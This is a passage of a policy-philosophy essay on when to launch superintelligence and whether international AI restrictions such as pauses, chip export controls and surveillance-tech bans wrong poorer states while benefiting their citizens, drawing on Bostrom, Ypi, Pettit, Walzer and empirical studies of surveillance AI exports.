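t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice is to launch at once when the initial risk is 5%, wait about eight months when it is 20%, and wait a little over nine years when it is 50%.

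This is the break-even rule with a much higher h. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, the constant rate that gives people 40 more years on average. But only about 0.75% of people die each year, because most people aren't old. The model therefore overstates deaths during a short delay. With a rate close to the real one, the best wait at an initial risk of 20% would be roughly a decade instead of eight months.

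In Bostrom's later models, caring less about the distant future usually favours waiting longer, while a large improvement in quality of life favours launching sooner. He also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can test the actual system. He recommends developing the capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't think the models justify any particular policy on their own, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving development to less cooperative states.

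Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and the old and sick are less able to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the best delay. People in poor countries are younger on average, but he argues that they still have fewer years left than people in rich countries because their life expectancy is lower.

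That argument depends on the benefits reaching them, and Bostrom leaves aside how countries would share the gains. Suppose a poor person has a one-in-ten chance of getting the new medicine. If it offers 1,400 years of life, launching now is still better than never launching as long as the risk is below 77%. If it offers 20 extra years, the limit drops to about 5%. The case for the poor taking large risks therefore depends mainly on the hope of extremely long lives.

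### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom for writing "not a word about consent". Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept a substantial risk of everyone's death for a chance of living to 1,000.

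In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued that a count of healthy life-years leaves out some of people's preferences, such as wanting their children to have happy lives or not wanting the world to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but said it was still useful to work out one part of a complicated moral question at a time. He added that wanting one's parents to live longer is a reason for an earlier launch.

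Another participant, cousin_it, pointed out that the models leave out fates worse than death. Powerful people might align superintelligence with their own wishes and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. This matters especially for the poor, who would have the least power to resist. If a pause lowered that risk too, it would benefit them more than D suggests. But a pause that concentrated control of AI in a few governments could make servitude more likely.

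### Risks imposed on people without a say

In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, writes that the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused a disputed number of deaths. The islanders downwind bore much of the risk but had no vote on the test.

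People in countries that came late to AI could make a similar complaint about frontier development. A farmer in Sindh doesn't own shares in American or Chinese AI companies and can't vote for the governments that regulate them, but she would die in a global catastrophe like everyone else, so she has grounds to demand that those governments restrict the companies. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives another reason not to leave the decision to the developers, because people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity.

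The same farmer could also object that she had no say in a pause. If she has a disease that a delayed model would have helped to cure, the governments that agreed to the pause have made a life-and-death decision for her too. Her lack of a say counts against both decisions, so it can't by itself show which one is right.

Many people think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to fail to give them a new benefit. That view favours restricting companies whose models endanger everyone. It is less clear that the view favours every restriction, because a government that stops a willing company from supplying a medicine does more than fail to help.

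Enforcement could extend the problem to countries that never built anything dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that enforcement must be global because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. As algorithms improve, the minimum size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor would shrink by a factor of three each year. A threshold of 900 chips would fall to 100 after two years, which could bring in a university's machines in Lahore.

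Giving people a say also requires choosing whom to count. A vote of governments could pass with support from states containing only a small minority of the world's people. Häggström's majority of individuals would avoid that, but it could still outvote the sick. Healthy people can wait for a safer launch, and they far outnumber the patients who will die within two years.

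## Can a restriction wrong a state and benefit its citizens?

A two-year pause could make the farmer in Sindh safer even if Pakistan's government voted against it. The government might still complain that the countries behind the pause had wronged Pakistan. That complaint depends on an argument with four premises:

1. One party can wrong another without making it worse off.
2. States or peoples can hold claims against other states.
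3. Some AI restrictions violate those claims.
4. A gain to a state's citizens doesn't cancel the wrong.

If all four are true, a restriction can wrong Pakistan while benefiting Pakistanis.

### Better off but still wronged

Suppose a surgeon repairing a woman's hernia also removes her appendix, although she told him not to. Tests later show that the appendix was about to burst. The surgeon may have saved her life, but he still wronged her, because the decision was hers.

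The political philosopher Lea Ypi makes a similar point in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, using the example of a forced marriage. Parents make their daughter marry a man who drinks and bullies her. Later they regret it, end the marriage and make her marry a richer and more refined man. Ypi accepts that the second husband is better, but she thinks the second marriage is no less wrong, because the daughter again has no say in whom she marries or how they will live.

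Ypi finds the same fault in colonial rule, which creates a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms. Colonisers usually make the rules without the colonised and in their own favour. A benign colonial government might make fair rules, but it would still have imposed them. Ypi's argument doesn't rely on nationalism or on a people's right to its territory, so a cosmopolitan can accept it.

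Some cosmopolitans would instead say that colonial rule is wrong only when it treats individuals unjustly, for example by exploiting or killing them. Similarly, one could say that the surgeon acted wrongly only because patients suffer when surgeons ignore refusals. That explains why hospitals need a rule about consent, but the woman could reasonably demand an apology even if the surgeon never ignored another refusal and no other patient heard about this one. The first premise therefore seems secure for individual people.

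Unlike operations, AI restrictions usually withhold something. A pharmacist doesn't need a customer's consent to refuse to sell him sleeping pills, but would need more justification to bar every other shop in town from serving him. American re-export rules resemble that ban because they limit what a company in Kuala Lumpur may sell to its neighbours.

### Whose claim a state's complaint expresses

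Philosophers disagree more about the second premise. Some think states have no claims of their own. Mikalsen quotes Beitz as calling self-determination "a means to the end of social justice". On this view, a colony had a right to independence only if independence would probably make its society less unjust. By the same reasoning, Pakistan's complaint about a pause consists only of the complaints of the Pakistanis whom the pause harms, so if it harms none of them, Pakistan has no complaint.

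Others think a state's claims are really its citizens' claims to govern themselves together. Suppose twenty households share a garden and vote to plant vegetables. A rich neighbour thinks they would be happier with flowers, so he digs up the beds and plants roses. Most households come to like the roses, but the neighbour has still made a decision that was theirs to make. Each household had an equal share in that decision, although none could make it alone.

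Kleingeld (2006), in *Defending the Plurality of States*, also argues that states matter because of what they mean to individuals. She replies to Anacharsis Cloots, a Prussian baron in revolutionary Paris. Cloots argued that if states exist to protect human rights, there should be only one state for all humanity, because separate states can always go to war. When French armies conquered Belgium, he wanted France to annex it, and he hoped France would grow into a world republic. Kleingeld objects that this kind of view overlooks how much democratic citizenship matters to the citizens of just states. The Belgians might have gained rights under Cloots's plan, but they would have had no choice about joining.

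Mikalsen adds a reason why outsiders can't simply supply the right laws. Even people who agree on general principles of justice can reasonably disagree about how to apply them. For example, Kenyans may disagree about whether employers should be allowed to let AI rank job applicants. If they settle this through a common legislature, nobody is subject to one person's private judgement, whereas even a wise decision by a foreign regulator would leave them living under someone else's choice.

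This account lets a normative individualist accept the argument's conclusion. "The pause wronged Pakistan" would mean that it wronged Pakistanis by overriding a decision they were entitled to make together. The same people could still benefit from the pause as patients. But each citizen's share in a national decision is tiny, which is a reason not to give the wrong too much weight. A sick child's claim to treatment might well matter more than a voter's one-in-100-million share.

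A third account treats states as agents with claims of their own. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that organised groups can form judgements and act on them in ways that don't simply repeat their members' views. Imagine a three-member council that will accept a pacing agreement only if the agreement makes the country safer and its terms are fair:

| | Safer? | Fair? | Accept? |
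|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the council's three members think the agreement is safer, and most think it is fair, yet most would reject it. If the council follows the majority on safety and fairness, it must accept an agreement that two of its members oppose. List and Pettit think such groups have to form views of their own to act consistently.

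Critics such as the philosopher Kirk Ludwig reply that we can explain everything a group does by what its members do. Even if List and Pettit are right, being an agent isn't enough to make a state matter for its own sake. A company can sign contracts and go to court, but few people think its bankruptcy is bad apart from its effects on workers, owners and customers. List and Pettit agree, and would give groups rights only where doing so benefits individuals.

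The accounts give different answers if a government opposes a foreign rule that all its citizens freely support. Someone who thinks states matter for their own sake might say the rule wrongs the state. If the claim to fair treatment belongs to the citizens, the rule seems to wrong no one, since they all want it. The second answer seems more plausible. It also fits the right to development, which belongs to persons and peoples under the 1986 Declaration.

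Ypi's account is less clear on this point. She defines colonialism as a relation between political groups but also says that everybody should have a say. Van Wietmarschen (2018), in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism*, traces an objection by Valentini to an ambiguity in Ypi's account. One possible answer to the question of whom colonialism wrongs is that it wrongs individuals by denying them equal terms as members of a group.

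### When a government speaks for its citizens

If the claim belongs to the citizens, a government needs some standing to make it on their behalf. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and a 1980 reply to critics, the American philosopher Michael Walzer argued that foreigners should normally presume a "fit" between a people and its government. He thought outsiders know too little about a country's history and loyalties to judge otherwise, except in extreme cases such as massacre or enslavement. In his view, the citizens' right to overthrow a bad government doesn't give foreign armies permission to do it for them.

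The philosopher David Luban replied that a people can be a real community and still reject its rulers. Beitz thought that states have a right against intervention, but that how far it protects a state depends on how just the state is.

Mikalsen sides with Walzer, who described sovereignty as giving people an arena in which they can fight for freedom and sometimes win it. Mikalsen thinks citizens can work towards freedom only within a state, so outsiders should protect even imperfect states from intervention.

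These arguments are mainly about invasion, which can destroy a state's institutions and kill its citizens. Refusing to sell chips does neither, so even someone who agrees with Walzer about war could accept the refusal. His presumption still seems useful for negotiations, because a conference that first had to decide which governments deserved a hearing might never get to AI, but negotiators can hear a government out without believing everything it says about its people.

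A government may also represent its people better on some subjects than on others. A military ruler who asks for an AI flood-warning system probably wants much the same thing as farmers on a flood plain. If he asks for cameras that recognise protesters, his interest conflicts with theirs. So it makes sense to ask what a government's leaders would gain from a request, and whether journalists, courts and opposition parties can challenge it. Even an elected government's interests can conflict with its citizens', for example if it wants to track its critics before an election.

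### Which restrictions violate a claim

The third premise covers several complaints. A restriction may apply unequal rules, exclude some countries from the decision, give one country power over another, or treat a people as unable to judge its own interests. A single restriction can do all of these, but the remedies differ.

Unequal rules can be justified, but they need a reason. A law that lets only doctors prescribe morphine is unequal but sensible. Rawls's principle that peoples are equal parties to their agreements also allows differences that they agree to. A rule that lets American companies run 100,000 chips but limits Brazilian companies to 1,000 would need a reason connected to the danger, such as better security at the American sites. If a Brazilian site were equally secure, Brazilians would have good reason to object to the lower limit.

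Large effects abroad aren't enough to justify a complaint about exclusion. American interest rates affect Brazil a great deal, yet few people think Brazilians should vote on them. The complaint is stronger when states impose rules on foreigners, as they do with re-export controls, or say their rules protect the whole world. On Ypi's account, people who share a political association should be equal authors of its rules and should get reasons they can understand. An ordinary refusal to trade may not create such an association, but a standing system of licences, inspections and penalties comes much closer. She also thinks unequal relations between independent states can still be neocolonial.

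Pettit, who understands freedom as non-domination, holds that a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could turn cruel at any time, even if he never does. His *A republican law of peoples* (2010) extends this idea to international affairs. It proposes that peoples with representative states should aim to be free from domination by each other and by multinational and international bodies. It also proposes that they should help less fortunate peoples get representative states.

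American control over access to AI models illustrates the worry. In June 2026, US officials briefly barred foreign nationals from two frontier models, then restored access at the end of the month. Ahmad (2026) reports in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* that such controls had apparently never before applied to commercial models already in wide use. He argues that the episode showed Pakistani universities and Indian hospitals that someone else could withdraw their tools. The US kept the power to interfere again after it restored access.

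Any supplier has some power over its customers, but a baker's refusal to sell someone bread hardly matters in a town with ten bakeries. Likewise, a hospital that could switch to a Chinese or open model within a week would have less to fear from Washington than one that would need two years. Binding rules would also help, such as six months' notice and a right of appeal to judges whom the exporter doesn't control.

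In *Free states for free citizens!?* (2016), Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni defend the related view that citizens can't be fully free if other countries dominate their state. They want international institutions that protect states from one another and that states control. Other republicans would give more power to global deliberation or even a world federation. A global AI licensing body could reduce Kenya's dependence on Washington, but Kenyans would need a way to hold it to account.

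Paternalism is a different complaint because it depends on the exporter's reason. An exporter that refuses to sell chips to Ghana in order to protect Americans may be selfish, but it is paternalistic only if it refuses because it thinks Ghanaians would waste their money on data centres. The philosopher Daniel Weltman discusses Agrawal and Buchanan's view that colonisers wronged people by regarding them as similar to children. He denies that this is the basic wrong of colonialism, because some obviously wrongful colonial rule didn't involve it. It can still be one of several wrongs, and an exporter is especially open to the charge of paternalism if it defends a restriction by saying that citizens abroad benefit.

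### Outweighing a wrong

The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Almost everyone thinks the hiker may do this but should pay the owner afterwards. Some philosophers would say that the hiker justifiably overrode the owner's claim without wronging the owner, but the hiker still owes something whether or not they are right.

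Ypi similarly allows that better laws under colonial rule might offset the wrong of imposing an association, but thinks the association would still be wrong in how it came about. This supports the fourth premise if "cancel" means "erase". Read this way, the premise doesn't rule out restrictions whose benefits are large enough to justify them.

If a safety limit lowered each Pakistani's risk of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point, it would save more than 2 million lives in expectation. It would be strange to give up that benefit only because Pakistan had no seat at the meeting that set the limit.

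But a benefit can excuse excluding Pakistan only if the benefit required the exclusion. Suppose consulting Pakistan would delay the limit by three months and raise the risk by 0.05 percentage points. That would kill more than 100,000 Pakistanis on average, so the other governments might reasonably act first and consult afterwards. But if they could have consulted Pakistan while drafting the limit, the lives saved don't excuse leaving it out.

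Pakistan has a parliament and a foreign ministry, so other governments can ask whether it accepts a restriction. An exporter that didn't ask might say that Pakistanis would have agreed, but that argument is weaker when asking was possible. Doctors reason this way about unconscious patients only because they can't ask them.

Ypi also thinks an injustice ends if the wronged group later gains a real share in an association and the rules come to follow its will. A restriction made without Pakistan could therefore become fair if Pakistan later helped to rewrite it. Higher incomes in Pakistan wouldn't make it fair.

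### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is openly unequal. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967, and bars its other members from acquiring one. In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and all members kept their right to peaceful nuclear energy.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably benefited people in countries without nuclear weapons. Brazil and Argentina each had a nuclear programme that worried the other, and both eventually joined the treaty. A Brazilian is arguably safer if neither country has the bomb than if both do. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty is not the only reason, because American security guarantees and the cost of the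 weapons also discouraged countries from building them.

Brazil has a weaker complaint than Pakistan in the earlier example, because it chose to join the nuclear treaty. Consent doesn't settle everything, since a weak country may sign a bad deal when the alternatives are worse. Ypi calls consent an "imperfect proxy" for what a party really wants, and points to the Treaty of Waitangi between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. In the English text the chiefs gave up sovereignty, while the Māori text let them keep something close to it. The nuclear treaty's terms were much clearer. Its non-nuclear members' best complaint is that the five nuclear powers have kept their weapons for more than half a century after promising to work towards disarmament.

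India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States still sanctioned Pakistan over its nuclear programme. Ahmad argues that the United States is now offering AI on terms similar to those it set for the "peaceful atom" in the 1950s, sharing the technology but reserving the right to take it back.

AI restrictions often lack the nuclear treaty's provisions for review and withdrawal. The treaty's members hold a review conference every five years and may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. The treaty originally ran for only 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states gave up a chance to make the next extension depend on disarmament. A country under American chip controls has no vote on whether they continue and can't withdraw from them.

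### Surveillance AI for a repressive state

Citizens may have the most to gain from restrictions on tools their own government would use against them. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether such tools work in China. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of government purchases, including about 28,000 public-security contracts with facial-recognition companies.

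Local police in China bought more of this AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a large administrative district, was one standard deviation higher, police purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher.

Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing prefectures that had more of it with those that had less wouldn't show whether it reduced later unrest. The researchers instead used weather, which police can't control. Certain conditions make unrest more likely on days when it is also breaking out elsewhere in China. In prefectures with one standard deviation more police AI, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. If that weather normally led to 20 extra incidents, it would lead to about 15 with more AI and about 10 with more AI and cameras.

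AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the results just reflect modern or well-run local governments. But only the weather varied by chance, so prefectures that bought more police AI may have differed in other ways. The estimate for AI without cameras is also fairly imprecise, and Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

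They found that repression helped the industry too. Within two years of winning a first police contract after local unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software, including commercial products. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 surveillance AI deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 of them and the United States in 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to import the technology, and they imported more of it from China in years of unrest. Their political institutions also tended to get worse, but in a commentary on interest.co.nz, the researchers say they don't interpret this as an effect of the AI. They think the regimes were seeking more control in several ways at once.

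Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, come closer to measuring an effect. They studied 153 projects by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received a project, they used data from other countries to estimate what would have happened without it. In autocracies, the projects increased surveillance, internet shutdowns, online censorship and the targeting of people for what they wrote online. They found none of these effects in democracies, perhaps because courts, legislatures and journalists limit what governments can do with the technology.

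Several African governments have bought surveillance systems without strong legal limits. According to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy* (2026), an Institute of Development Studies report found that 11 countries had spent at least $2 billion on Chinese surveillance technology for public spaces. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* adds that the same report found little independent evidence that the cameras reduce crime. The cameras tended to appear around protest routes and opposition activity.

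Suppose exporters refuse to sell facial recognition to a dictator's police. If states have no claims of their own, the only question is what the refusal does to people. If a state's claims belong to its self-governing citizens, the dictator can't easily invoke them, because his subjects don't govern through him. Pettit also holds that only representative states have a claim to non-domination.

*The Domination of States* argues against that limit, on the grounds that whoever dominates a state, representative or not, also dominates its people's power to decide what kind of state to have. This seems right when a foreign power uses sanctions to choose a country's next president. But refusing to sell cameras doesn't take that power from the people, and may help them use it. Walzer's reason for respecting sovereignty also supports the refusal, because people can't easily fight for freedom if the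 police recognise every face at a protest.

The argument that the restriction wrongs the state therefore fails at its third premise in this case, unless exporters restrict more than they need to. A ban on all advanced chips would also affect hospitals and universities, so a ban on surveillance products for the police would be easier to defend. Brookings' *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* suggests regulating the trade like products whose harms spread to other countries.

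A ban might not benefit citizens much if only one country imposed it. The United States accounted for about 13% of the deals that Beraja and colleagues recorded, and a dictator it refused could buy from China. Surveillance may also fail its buyers in the long run, though too late to help protesters whom the police have already identified. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* suggests that tools of control may create the discontent they are meant to suppress.

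### A safety limit that a poor democracy rejected

Suppose Ghana's parliament votes 150 to 120 against an agreement to limit large data centres, but its parties impose the limit on Ghana anyway by cutting off its chip supply. Under the break-even rule for safety and delay, the limit lowers an average Ghanaian's risk of dying in a catastrophe by 1 percentage point. The delay offsets 0.4 points of that benefit, so the average Ghanaian is 0.6 points better off.

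The limit itself might not violate Ghanaians' claim to govern themselves, because that claim doesn't include a right to endanger people in Togo. If an unsafe model trained in Accra could kill people everywhere, other countries are justified in protecting themselves. But the same reasoning gives Ghanaians a claim against California, where such a model is much more likely to be trained. A limit that covered Accra and exempted California would be hard to defend as a safety measure.

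How the parties made the decision matters too. If Ghana took part in the talks on equal terms and lost, it was merely outvoted. But if the parties wrote the limit without Ghana and then presented it as final, they excluded Ghanaians from a decision that binds them. Ypi thinks a party may be wrong to refuse a fair offer of cooperation, but that its refusal doesn't entitle the other side to force it to accept. Ghana's refusal to sign therefore wouldn't be enough to justify the chip cut-off, and the parties would have to defend the cut-off as protection against a real danger.

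The members of parliament who voted for the agreement got the result they wanted. But if the claim belongs to citizens together, the parties wronged these members too by overriding their parliament. Perhaps few of them would mind, which suggests that the wrong, though real, is modest. It would be more serious if the parties overrode Ghana's parliament every year.

### Equal limits that harm the poor

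Treating states fairly doesn't guarantee that people do well. Suppose 150 governments negotiate and all agree to a five-year AI pause on equal terms, and it lowers everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by 3 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old man in Kano has a 0.05% chance each year of dying from something the delayed AI would prevent. He needs a reduction of only about 0.25 points to come out ahead, so the pause benefits him. An older neighbour with serious heart disease, whose yearly chance is 5%, needs a reduction of roughly 25 points, so the pause leaves that neighbour much worse off.

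Nigeria has no complaint, because it had an equal say and agreed, but the neighbour may still have one. She could fairly ask her government why it didn't insist on money for heart treatment as a condition of signing. A cosmopolitan would say she could ask the other 149 governments the same question, since they also made the rule that affects her.

If Nigeria's government won a fair election, a sick Nigerian woman had some say in its decision to accept a pause on AI, although the healthy majority could easily outvote her. In a dictatorship she would have had none, and the dictator's signature wouldn't show that she had agreed. Even a perfect democracy would still have to justify the pause to her, because being able to vote wouldn't treat her illness. The most direct remedy is to pay for existing treatment, which would lower her chance of dying during the pause.

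### Voice, reasons, review and an end date

Even when the benefits of a restriction outweigh a wrong, the countries that impose it still have to make the wrong as small and as short as they can. If they left a state out of the decision, the fitting remedy is to include it in the next one, because money is a poor remedy for exclusion. Paying Ghana $50 million, for example, might compensate Ghanaians for other losses, but it wouldn't give them a say.

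A country given a say in a restriction should have some chance of changing it. BIS is taking public comments on its November 2026 chip rule, but American officials alone will decide. An affected country would have more say if it could propose amendments and get a written answer to each, or if a joint panel could send a licence refusal back for reconsideration. Where a government represents its people badly, the panel could also hear from doctors, opposition parties and minority groups.

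The reasons for a restriction have to be specific enough for the restricted state to dispute. Malaysia could investigate a claim that three companies in Johor passed on restricted servers, but it can't answer a bare appeal to "national security". Exporters can't publish every intelligence report, but they could show the evidence to a few cleared experts from the affected countries, who could at least tell their governments whether it exists.

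Regular reviews allow a rule to be updated as the facts change. Software improves quickly, so a chip threshold that is sensible this year may soon be too high to keep people safe, or so low that it restricts hospitals needlessly. Reviewers could ask whether the rule still reduces a real danger, whether a narrower rule would work as well, and who has gone without treatment or work because of the current one. Because the exporter holds most of the evidence, it should have to justify keeping the rule.

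Ypi's account of necessity also supports an end date. She allows desperate newcomers to use land or resources without the residents' agreement, but only provisionally. They can't turn that use into a permanent right, and both sides have to reconsider it once they have fair common institutions. Similarly, an emergency may justify a government restricting chips on its own for a year, but not running a permanent system of restrictions on its own.

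A limit on frontier training with a fixed end date might expire before the models are safe. The parties could instead let the limit lapse after two years unless they vote to renew it, with Ghana voting this time. If the models are still dangerous, supporters of renewal should be able to persuade enough of the countries that live under the limit to vote for it. They might fail even with good evidence, so the parties could allow a single six-month emergency extension while talks continue.
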